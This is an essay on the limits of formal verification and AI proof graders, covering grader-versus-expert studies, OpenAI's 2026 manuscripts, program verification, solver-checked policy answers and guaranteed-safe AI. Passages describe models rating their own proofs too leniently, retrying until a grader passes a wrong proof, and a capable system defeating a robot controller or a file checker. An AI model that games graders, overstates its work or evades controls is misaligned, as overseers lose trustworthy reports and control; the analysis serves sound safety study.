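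When a kernel checks a proof, the soundness of its rules protects the result, whatever mistakes the model made in producing the proof. No theorem limits what a language model may accept when it judges a proof written in prose, so its approval is evidence only so far as such models have usually been right about similar proofs. A good record doesn't amount to soundness, but it may still make the model's approval strong evidence if the record is good enough.

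### Comparing model graders with experts

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. The researchers started from correct solutions and planted errors in them, such as a lemma used without justification. Experts then graded each solution from 0 to 7.

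The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts scored 0.76. All the models scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Given only the problem and the proof, the best model scored 0.53.

The lower figure is more relevant to research, because a new theorem has no reference solution. OpenAI made a similar point in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), about its own attempts at a set of ten research-level problems called First Proof. It wrote that the correctness of such attempts "is hard to establish without expert review".

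Generous graders are a particular problem because they pass wrong proofs. Ospanov and colleagues looked at four models in more detail and found that, with a standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.35 and 2.24 points too many on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.69 too few. Newer models have overtaken these, so the best current graders probably do better.

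*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, which uses OpenAI's o3, a model now several generations old. ProofGrader graded 10.8 per cent of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2 per cent more than a point too low. A common mistake was treating a fatal gap as a small omission. When a proof relied on a false general claim, ProofGrader often marked the claim only as needing more justification, and gave partial credit for a method that could not work.

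*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a more favourable result from comparing a program called ProofAutoGrader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The correlation between the program's and the experts' average grades for each model was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But grades that are too high and too low can cancel out in an average, so a grader can rank models well and still misjudge many single proofs. When Ospanov and colleagues used ProofAutoGrader's prompt with their four models, agreement on single proofs ranged from 0.19 to 0.52. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* itself recommends using the program alongside human checking.

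Someone deciding whether to believe a theorem needs a yes or a no rather than a mark out of seven. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, also since overtaken, to detect solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Its F1 score against expert labels was 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that were faulty with the share of faulty solutions that were flagged. If the two shares were equal, the model missed one faulty solution in ten.

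Experts are not perfect judges either. The two in the Olympiad study gave the same grade only 58 per cent of the time, though they were within a point of each other 85 per cent of the time. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers proofs about graphs, a model agreed with experts about as well as two of the experts agreed with each other, but it seemed to have trouble with subtle errors about definitions in long proofs. Much of the experts' disagreement may be about partial credit. When experts labelled proofs simply as correct or incorrect for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), they marked fewer than 3 per cent as uncertain.

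### Models that grade their own proofs

A system that could find its own mistakes would need less outside checking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct, and was less strict than a separate model trained to verify proofs. However, it could improve a proof when given the verifier's feedback on what was wrong.

The developers therefore changed what the training rewarded. The model writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and the verifier scores both. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the highest reward. If the model wrongly assesses its proof as correct, it loses the part of the reward that depends on the assessment's accuracy.

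Ospanov and colleagues give some evidence about how far training can improve a grader, though not one that grades its own proofs. They trained two small models on artificial examples of flawed proofs, with these effects on agreement:

| Model | With a reference solution | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 → 0.47 | −0.11 → 0.06 |

Training helped a good deal when the grader had a correct proof to compare against. Without one, both models still did little better than chance after training. They were small and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so a large model might gain more from training.

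DeepSeek's method is also limited because it defines "accurate" as agreeing with the verifier, which is itself a language model. If the verifier regularly misses some kind of mistake, the training will reward the prover for missing it too.

### What a passing grade is worth

Suppose that 30 per cent of an AI system's proofs are correct, and that a grader passes 95 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it passes 285 of the 300 correct ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. The share of passed proofs that are correct is

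285 / (285 + 70) ≈ 0.80.

The grader was useful, since a proof picked at random had only a 30 per cent chance of being correct. A pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 9.5 (0.95 divided by 0.10). That factor stays the same on harder problems, but the odds before grading are lower.

| Share correct before grading | Share correct among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 30% | 80% |
| 3% | 23% |
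| 0.3% | 3% |

The same grader that works fairly well on exercises is therefore nearly useless for famous open problems, where almost every attempt is wrong.

Repeated attempts cause a further problem. If a system produces wrong proofs one after another until the grader passes one, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance, then the probability of success within 20 tries is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

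A reader who sees only the proof that passed may not know about the earlier attempts. If one grader passes 10 per cent of wrong proofs, adding a second, independent grader with the same error rate reduces the chance that a wrong proof passes both to 1 per cent. The chance that at least one wrong proof passes both is still 18 per cent after 20 wrong attempts and 87 per cent after 200, a number of attempts that AI systems can easily make.

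The second grader helps that much only if its errors are independent of the first one's, which is doubtful when the same model, or a similar one, writes the proofs and grades them. A model that writes a false step may well accept the same step when grading. ProofGrader, which is based on o3, made more errors on o3's solutions (28.9 per cent) than on those by other models (23.3 and 16.9 per cent). This could be partly because o3's solutions are harder to grade, but it is what one would expect if the writer and the grader shared some mistakes.

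If shared mistakes raised the chance of passing a wrong proof from 10 to 40 per cent, only about half of the passed proofs would be correct:

285 / (285 + 280) ≈ 0.50.

With five independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one is accepted would then be 92 per cent. Real attempts may not be independent, since a model often repeats a mistake. If the grader detects that mistake, it rejects the repeats too, and 20 attempts may be little more likely than one to get a wrong proof accepted. A grader that makes the same mistake accepts the first attempt.

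Having the same model grade a proof repeatedly doesn't remove a mistake that its gradings share. When Ospanov and colleagues had each model grade every proof 16 times and took the most common grade, agreement with the experts improved by only about 5 per cent on average over a single grading. They had set the models to give fairly consistent answers, which also limits how much repetition can help.

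A kernel has no comparable error rate on ordinary proofs because it checks each step against fixed rules instead of estimating whether the proof is correct. A wrong sign produces a step that no rule permits, and the kernel rejects that step every time it is submitted, however persuasive the wording. The kernel bugs of 2026 were triggered by unusual constructions that honest mistakes hardly ever produce.

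### OpenAI's manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, written by an unreleased model, allow a rough comparison between proofs that a kernel has checked and proofs that it has not. They cover 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Roughly 42 per cent of the main results have Lean formalisations, according to the repository's introduction, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites. That would be about 156 if each family has one main result, close to the 162 that DeMillo and Lipton counted.

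OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that some without Lean proofs could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

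Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI found the error itself within a day, it could presumably have found it before publishing.

Lean's kernel would reject a step with a fatal sign error, so the claims in the three withdrawn manuscripts either had no Lean proof or had one that used a different argument. The error shows how mistakes can spread when a model builds on its own unverified results. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that the error had spread, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*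 (2026).

Sutherland, who ran the checks on the Riemann proof, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. But he expected some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about the proofs without Lean versions, which are slow to read. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal check.

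Some readers also asked a model to grade the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that its writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That is some reason for caution, but an older model might also fail to follow a stronger model's correct argument, so the verdict alone doesn't show which model was wrong.

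Doubts about the formalised results mostly concern what the Lean code proves. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the best-known families and labelled 19 as having their headline result in Lean. In five others, the Lean proof covered only a companion result. For one of the 19, the manuscript claims to prove two of Kurt Mahler's conjectures about the volumes of convex shapes, but the Lean label applies only to the one about symmetric shapes. Xie did not compile any of the Lean code, so the survey doesn't confirm that the proofs pass Lean's check.

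OpenAI says the same model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the kernel's check warrants the theorem but not the paper's argument. A mathematician who wanted to reuse a lemma from the paper would have to check it separately.

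These cases don't give an error rate for either group. OpenAI did not choose at random which results to formalise, and simpler arguments may have been easier to put into Lean. Outside readers had also examined only a small part of the release. Still, a Lean proof reduces what a reader has to check. Instead of working out whether the argument is sound, the reader mainly has to confirm that the theorem checked in Lean is the one advertised, which usually takes much less reading.

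OpenAI has not always treated its models' confidence as sufficient. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind modern particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

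### The case for model graders

A formal check is often unavailable, or takes far more work than the proof itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to an Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. The Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. For most of OpenAI's manuscripts, the practical alternatives to a model grader in October were a busy specialist or no reader. If a grader's approval raises the chance that a proof is correct from 30 to 80 per cent, the grader is a good way to decide what the specialist should read first.

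Better procedures can also make graders more accurate. *RefGrader* (2025) found that grading in several steps, with reference solutions, worked substantially better than asking a model to grade in one pass. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review each result from their swarms, and found no major scientific error in the part they had checked themselves. They consider the error rate of such reviews an open research question, and advise institutions to plan for the possibility that agents become as reliable as expert reviewers.

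Graders can also answer questions that a kernel cannot, such as whether a proof contains a new idea. For each family in the survey, Xie had an AI system read the manuscript, pick up to three promising devices, follow them through the proof and compare them with earlier work. One of them, a lemma about simple logical circuits, led to a further result that Xie presents as an extension of the original theorem. A kernel would treat that lemma no differently from thousands of routine ones. Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional, because some comparisons relied on the model's existing knowledge instead of a new literature search.

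The best evidence for model graders concerns formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents Lean versions of 50 theorems. After people wrote and reviewed the statements, they had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search for mistakes. The models found errors that the reviewers had missed in 11 statements. In seven other cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

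No kernel could have produced these objections, and such audits are much needed. By 2 October 2026, DeepMind's library of formalised conjectures contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misformalisations. The Tau Ceti Project, which develops mathematics in Lean, instructs its AI reviewers to look for misformalisations and vacuously true statements as part of routine review.

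A fallible grader works well for this purpose because people can check its objections. If a model flags a theorem as false when *n* = 0, a mathematician can try *n* = 0. The researchers working on the *Annals* statements reviewed each reported mistake by hand before correcting it, so a false alarm took them only a little time. An approval doesn't point to anything specific to check, so confirming that a 200-page proof has no gap requires someone to read all 200 pages or write a formal version that a kernel can check.

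## How far does the guarantee reach outside mathematics?

Unlike a proof about prime numbers, which is about the numbers themselves, a proof about a program, a leave policy or a robot is about somebody's description of it, and a checker cannot detect that the description is wrong. The further a conclusion is from mathematics, the more the guarantee depends on two of the four conditions, that the premises are true and that the formal statement expresses the claim. Software is closest to mathematics because a program is already written in an exact language.

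### Fetzer's argument

In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare called programming an exact science, in which one could in principle deduce from a program's text everything it would do. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove conclusive results about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a running program is part of a physical system, whose behavior they can learn only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs. A proof might show that a routine adds any two numbers correctly, but not that the chip's wiring is intact.

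Ten computer scientists replied to Fetzer's article in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter of March 1989. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised one. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

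The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought that many people on both sides of the debate had confused a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems are about the model. They apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it, and usually only experience can show how well it fits. This is true of all applied mathematics, including the calculations that predict eclipses, which people still use even though they lack mathematical certainty. Barwise added that models of computers are better than most, because people build computers and know how they work.

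A correction to Barwise's article shows how easily the confusion arises. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that Barwise had misquoted Hoare by omitting the words "in any given environment" from a remark about the consequences of executing a program. Barwise replied that the missing words didn't settle the matter, since "environment" could mean a program's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection applies only if it means the physical surroundings.

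Fetzer also compared a program to a scientific theory about the machine that runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* objects that people don't treat programs this way. Scientists revise a theory that doesn't fit the facts. But if a computer calculates 13 × 74 and stores anything other than 962, its owner concludes the computer is faulty and leaves the program alone.

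The two sides were closer than their language suggested. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. His strongest claim, that verifying a program is impossible, has a short refutation. Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer* that verification compares a program with a specification, and every program provably meets a specification that is trivially true. Because such a specification places no requirements on the program, the refutation also shows that the word "verified" means little to someone who hasn't seen the specification.

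Barwise worried more that a program can carry out its algorithm perfectly even when the algorithm is wrong for the job. Proving that a whole system does its job would require a model of its surroundings and its users, including what they believe about the program and whether they can use a mouse quickly. He thought modelling a computer, or even the solar system, was easy by comparison.

Lawrence Paulson, the co-creator of Isabelle, argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether, which engineers don't do. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a full proof of its functions, but its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. Paulson also explains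 why testing cannot replace proof. A motorist can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but software that has run well so far can still fail disastrously under one very specific and seemingly harmless condition.

### A proved compression library

In 2026 an AI system produced a good test of these distinctions. The software library zlib compresses data, and countless programs contain it. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison, in which Claude rewrote zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved theorems about it. With shorter names, the main one is:

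```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (small : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem guarantees that compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of how Claude built the proof, which limited the number of steps the functions could take. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) quotes a later theorem for the core format that lets the user choose the limit, and counts about 660 sessions with Claude over two months.

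No amount of testing could establish this. There are 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible inputs of just ten bytes.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that compression makes anything smaller, since it would still hold if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. It also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files; the evidence for that comes from the tests. The theorem covers only data that `compress` produced, so it doesn't cover a file that an attacker builds by other means and sends to the library.

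In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author had Claude attack the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up if it knew the code was verified. Claude then used *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults elsewhere.

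One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes of data, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. Numbers on a 64-bit computer start again from zero when they reach 2⁶⁴, much as a car's mileage counter does after its highest number. For the largest possible *n*,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which the computer records as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes for an almost unlimited amount of data, and whatever didn't fit could overwrite neighbouring memory. Attackers often exploit errors of this kind. A ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger it, and every version of Lean 4 up to then was affected.

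The other fault was in the library's code for opening ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It did not check the size an archive listed for its contents, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request that much memory and crash.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which is about mathematical functions on sequences of bytes. In the mathematical description, storing a sequence always works. The runtime fault occurred where the machine departed from that description, as Fetzer said a machine might. The archive fault was in code that no theorem covered. The distinction won't matter to someone whose server crashes, but it means programmers can fix both faults without changing the proof.

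Other verified software shows the same pattern. Researchers who tested C compilers in 2011 found errors in the unverified front end of the compiler CompCert but none in its verified optimisation passes. In February 2026 Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries (*Cryspen Series*, 2026). Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, but both claims could be true. A customer who hears only that a library is "verified" can't tell which parts were verified.

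The theorems can also be weaker than they sound. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using AI to verify cryptographic code already in use. Its main example is a function that sets how far each round of a calculation shrinks a problem. An AI prover called Aleph proved one theorem that the result never exceeds a permitted maximum and a second that it never exceeds the distance left to the target. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems without ever shrinking anything. The second theorem, as printed in the paper, also covers only the case where no further input is waiting.

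Klaus and her colleagues had to translate the Rust code into Lean before anyone could prove anything about it. They note that an independent analysis had found that one of their translation tools changed the meaning of some Rust code, so they used that tool only for simple functions, where they consider it reliable. People still chose the properties to prove and did much of the harder proof work by hand.

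### Turning sentences into logic

For software, such a translation at least goes from one exact language to another, but a company's leave policy is in English, and so is the question an employee asks a chatbot about it.

Several systems now translate such texts into logic and have a solver check the answer. *VERAFI* (2025) outlines the method behind one of them, Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks. A language model turns a written policy into formal rules, each with a plain-language version. The rules are in a format for SMT solvers such as z3, which are like SAT solvers but can also handle arithmetic.

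*VeriCoT* (2025) applies the idea to a model's step-by-step reasoning. For each step, the system does the following:

- It translates the step into a logical formula.
- It has z3 check whether the formula follows from what the system has already established. If the established facts rule the formula out, it reports a contradiction.
- If the formula neither follows nor conflicts, it looks in the source text for further premises that would support the step.
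- If it finds none, it marks the step as ungrounded, and if it couldn't translate the step, as untranslatable.

It accepts the reasoning as valid if it finds a consistent set of premises from which every step follows.

Take an invented policy with two sentences: "Staff may take study leave once they have worked here for 12 months. Months of unpaid leave do not count." Maya started 14 months ago and has taken three months of unpaid leave. A chatbot tells her that she may take study leave. After some lines that declare the names, the input to a solver might be:

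```lisp
(assert (= eligible (>= (- since_start unpaid) 12)))
(assert (= since_start 14))
(assert (= unpaid 3))
(assert eligible)
(check-sat)
```

The first line states the policy that an employee is eligible exactly when the months since she started, minus her months of unpaid leave, come to at least 12. The next two lines give the facts about Maya, and the fourth adds the chatbot's answer. Since 14 − 3 is 11, the answer contradicts the policy, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". To confirm a "yes", the system would assert that she is *not* eligible and check that the solver again returns "unsatisfiable". If each assertion were satisfiable when tested separately, the policy and facts would not settle whether she is eligible.

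Now suppose the language model misreads the second sentence. "Do not count" could mean "do not count against the employee", and the model leaves unpaid leave out of the rule. Or suppose the rule is right, but the personnel database doesn't yet show Maya's unpaid leave.

| What went wrong | Rule | Months since start, unpaid | Solver's conclusion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Subtract unpaid leave | 14, 3 | Not eligible | Not eligible |
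| One clause mistranslated | Ignore unpaid leave | 14, 3 | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Record out of date | Subtract unpaid leave | 14, 0 | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Mistranslated, but harmlessly | Ignore unpaid leave | 20, 3 | Eligible | Eligible |

The solver makes no mistake in any row. In the second and third rows, a verified checker could accept the solver's certificate, and Maya would still get a wrong answer marked "verified". A signed record from the database wouldn't help in the third row, because the record would be genuine but out of date.

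VeriCoT's search for premises could also cause a problem, because the system looks for premises that support a step. If it picked out only the first sentence of the policy, "she may take study leave" would follow from her 14 months, and the reasoning would pass even though the second sentence would have blocked it.

The last row of the table matters for anyone who measures such a system's accuracy in the obvious way, by comparing its verdicts with answers that people have worked out. Suppose a company tries 100 past questions, and unpaid leave makes a difference in only three of them. The mistranslated rule then scores 97 per cent, which looks like a small random error rate, but everyone in Maya's position will get the wrong answer every time they ask. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes a model trained to catch translations that are wrong but leave the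 solver's verdict unchanged. Such a model is also fallible, but it could help people find the rules that need a second look.

*Position* (2026) argues that if a language model translates the problem and a sound program checks the reasoning, every accepted conclusion still follows from the translated premises. If another neural network checks it instead, even the logic is only probably right. The paper credits Lean's kernel with one prover's success rate of 95.08 per cent on miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems. The argument for using a solver to do the reasoning is a good one, but this figure is for proving statements that are already formal. Success rates were much lower when researchers also tested the translation from English.

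Amazon's plain-language versions of the rules let people check a translation, but they have the same weakness as translating Lean back into English. A personnel manager may read "unpaid months do not count" beside the faulty rule and approve it, because the sentence is as ambiguous as the original. She would do better to try an example, such as someone employed for 14 months, including three on unpaid leave.

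The difference between a valid derivation and a true conclusion is more serious in medicine. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-written radiology reports, which list findings from an image and then give a diagnosis. A solver tests whether the diagnosis follows from the findings, using medical rules that clinicians have reviewed. This check found important reasoning errors that comparisons of wording had missed. Removing unsupported diagnoses made the remaining ones more reliable, but it also removed some correct ones. However, the findings come from the same AI model as the diagnosis. If the model misses a shadow on the lung and concludes that the lungs are clear, the report is consistent and passes.

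### A patent system that lists its unverified inputs

In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, Koomullil (2026) is unusually open about where his guarantee ends. A patent claim lists the features that define an invention. His system uses a language model to divide the claim into features and score how well each one matches documents about a product. Lean then combines the scores into an overall "coverage" between 0 and 100.

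In a simplified case, suppose a claim has three equally important features, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. The coverage is

(90 + 80 + 40) / 3 = 70.

If the model misread a data sheet and gave the third feature a value of 70, the coverage would be 80, and Lean would still certify that figure. Koomullil compares his system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but leaves the user responsible for the numbers entered.

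He also lists the status of each result. The machine-checked ones include proofs that the features don't depend on each other in a circle, that coverage stays between 0 and 100, and that the program computes the intended weighted average. Most of the results about harder legal questions, such as whether a company is free to sell a product, are informal sketches. He tested the system on a made-up claim for a memory module, so he had no court decision to compare its output with.

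Lawyers disagree about whether a product has a certain feature, and rarely about how to take an average, but it is the language model that judges whether the feature is present. That judgement can decide the case, because under the usual rule a product literally infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists, so a coverage of 80 doesn't settle the question. The formal part of the system therefore gives little warrant for a conclusion about infringement. Its list of unverified inputs is more useful, because it shows a lawyer which scores to check.

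### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system will behave safely in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, a precise statement of what must or must not happen;
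- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee has to be quantitative. It may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The world model has to cover every effect that matters for the specification but can leave out the rest. Where details are uncertain, it should, if feasible, allow for more outcomes than can actually occur.

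A warehouse robot makes a simple example, with invented numbers. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. According to the world model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, people walk at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot can stop within one second of detecting someone. In that second, the gap between robot and person shrinks by at most

(2 + 2) × 1 = 4 metres.

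Suppose a simple controller stops the robot as soon as anyone comes within 5 metres. The robot will then always stop before it reaches anyone. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot plans its route, so an opaque neural network could plan it as long as the network couldn't override the controller.

The guarantee fails if someone runs at 6 metres per second, because the gap can then shrink by 8 metres. It also fails if the floor is wet and braking takes longer, or if a worker steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead. The designers could allow for people running at up to 8 metres per second by making the robot stop whenever anyone is within 11 metres, but in a busy warehouse it might then hardly move. A more cautious world model is more likely to be right, but it can make the system less useful.

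The specification might be wrong too. A robot that meets a specification never to touch anyone could still block a fire exit. For some systems, people will also disagree about what to specify. De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor contains values as well as logic, though writing it down at least lets other people inspect it.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that building powerful AI systems to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees control over them, because even a very intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. AI can do the laborious work of writing the programs and finding the proofs, while people need to trust only a simple checker.

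The events of 2026 support the second part of this argument, since AI systems now write proofs that people could not have produced by hand. The first part holds only inside the world model. An intelligent system may be able to make a premise false even though the proof remains valid. For example, if the proof about the robot assumes that its sensors work, a system trying to get past the controller could persuade someone to unplug them. The more capable the system, the more likely it is to find something the model left out.

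### Can anyone trust the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) mainly objects to extending the guarantee beyond mathematics. Formal verification deduces results from complete sets of rules, and he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even if they did, he thinks it would be very difficult to get models and measurements accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

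Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Some defenders reply that the Standard Model of particle physics is already a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday life. This answers only part of Dickson's objection, because nobody can measure every particle in a warehouse or calculate from particles whether a worker will run.

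A better reply is that engineers can design a system to be verifiable. This also answers a common objection from the halting problem, the result that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Engineers only have to verify the program they build, and they can choose one that comes with a proof. Similarly, they don't have to model every warehouse. They can put up a fence, limit the robot's speed mechanically, and remove the shelves that block its view. Each change makes an assumption of the proof easier to satisfy.

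This works best where people control the surroundings. It is less useful for getting a guarantee about an AI system that advises a government or talks to millions of people, because nobody can control what people do with advice.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that doubts about the world model remain. As with Adams's bound, the probability that the world departs from the model adds to the limit the verifier proves. If that limit is one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the warehouse will break one of the assumptions, the guaranteed limit is just over 1 per cent. But the scheme still helps, because it replaces a vague worry about a neural network's behaviour with a list of assumptions about floors, sensors and walking speeds that engineers can test. Hatfield-Dodds could start from that list when applying his own method.

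The systems built since 2024 are much narrower than the proposal. The verified compression library is a component a safe system might use, and the clinical checker tests only whether one part of a report supports another. LeanGuard, published in November 2026, comes closer because it concerns an AI agent's actions. Agents act by calling tools, such as programs that send messages or change files, and LeanGuard uses Lean to check the calls an agent proposes.

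Checking an AI agent's tool calls is a sensible place to start, because each call is already formal text and a program can block it before it runs. But a proof about a call still depends on a model of the system it runs on. Suppose a rule allows an agent to write only to files in its own folder, and a checker proves that every approved call names a file there. If one of those files is a link to the company's payroll records, the agent could overwrite them through a call that the checker correctly approved, because the model treated a file's name as its location.
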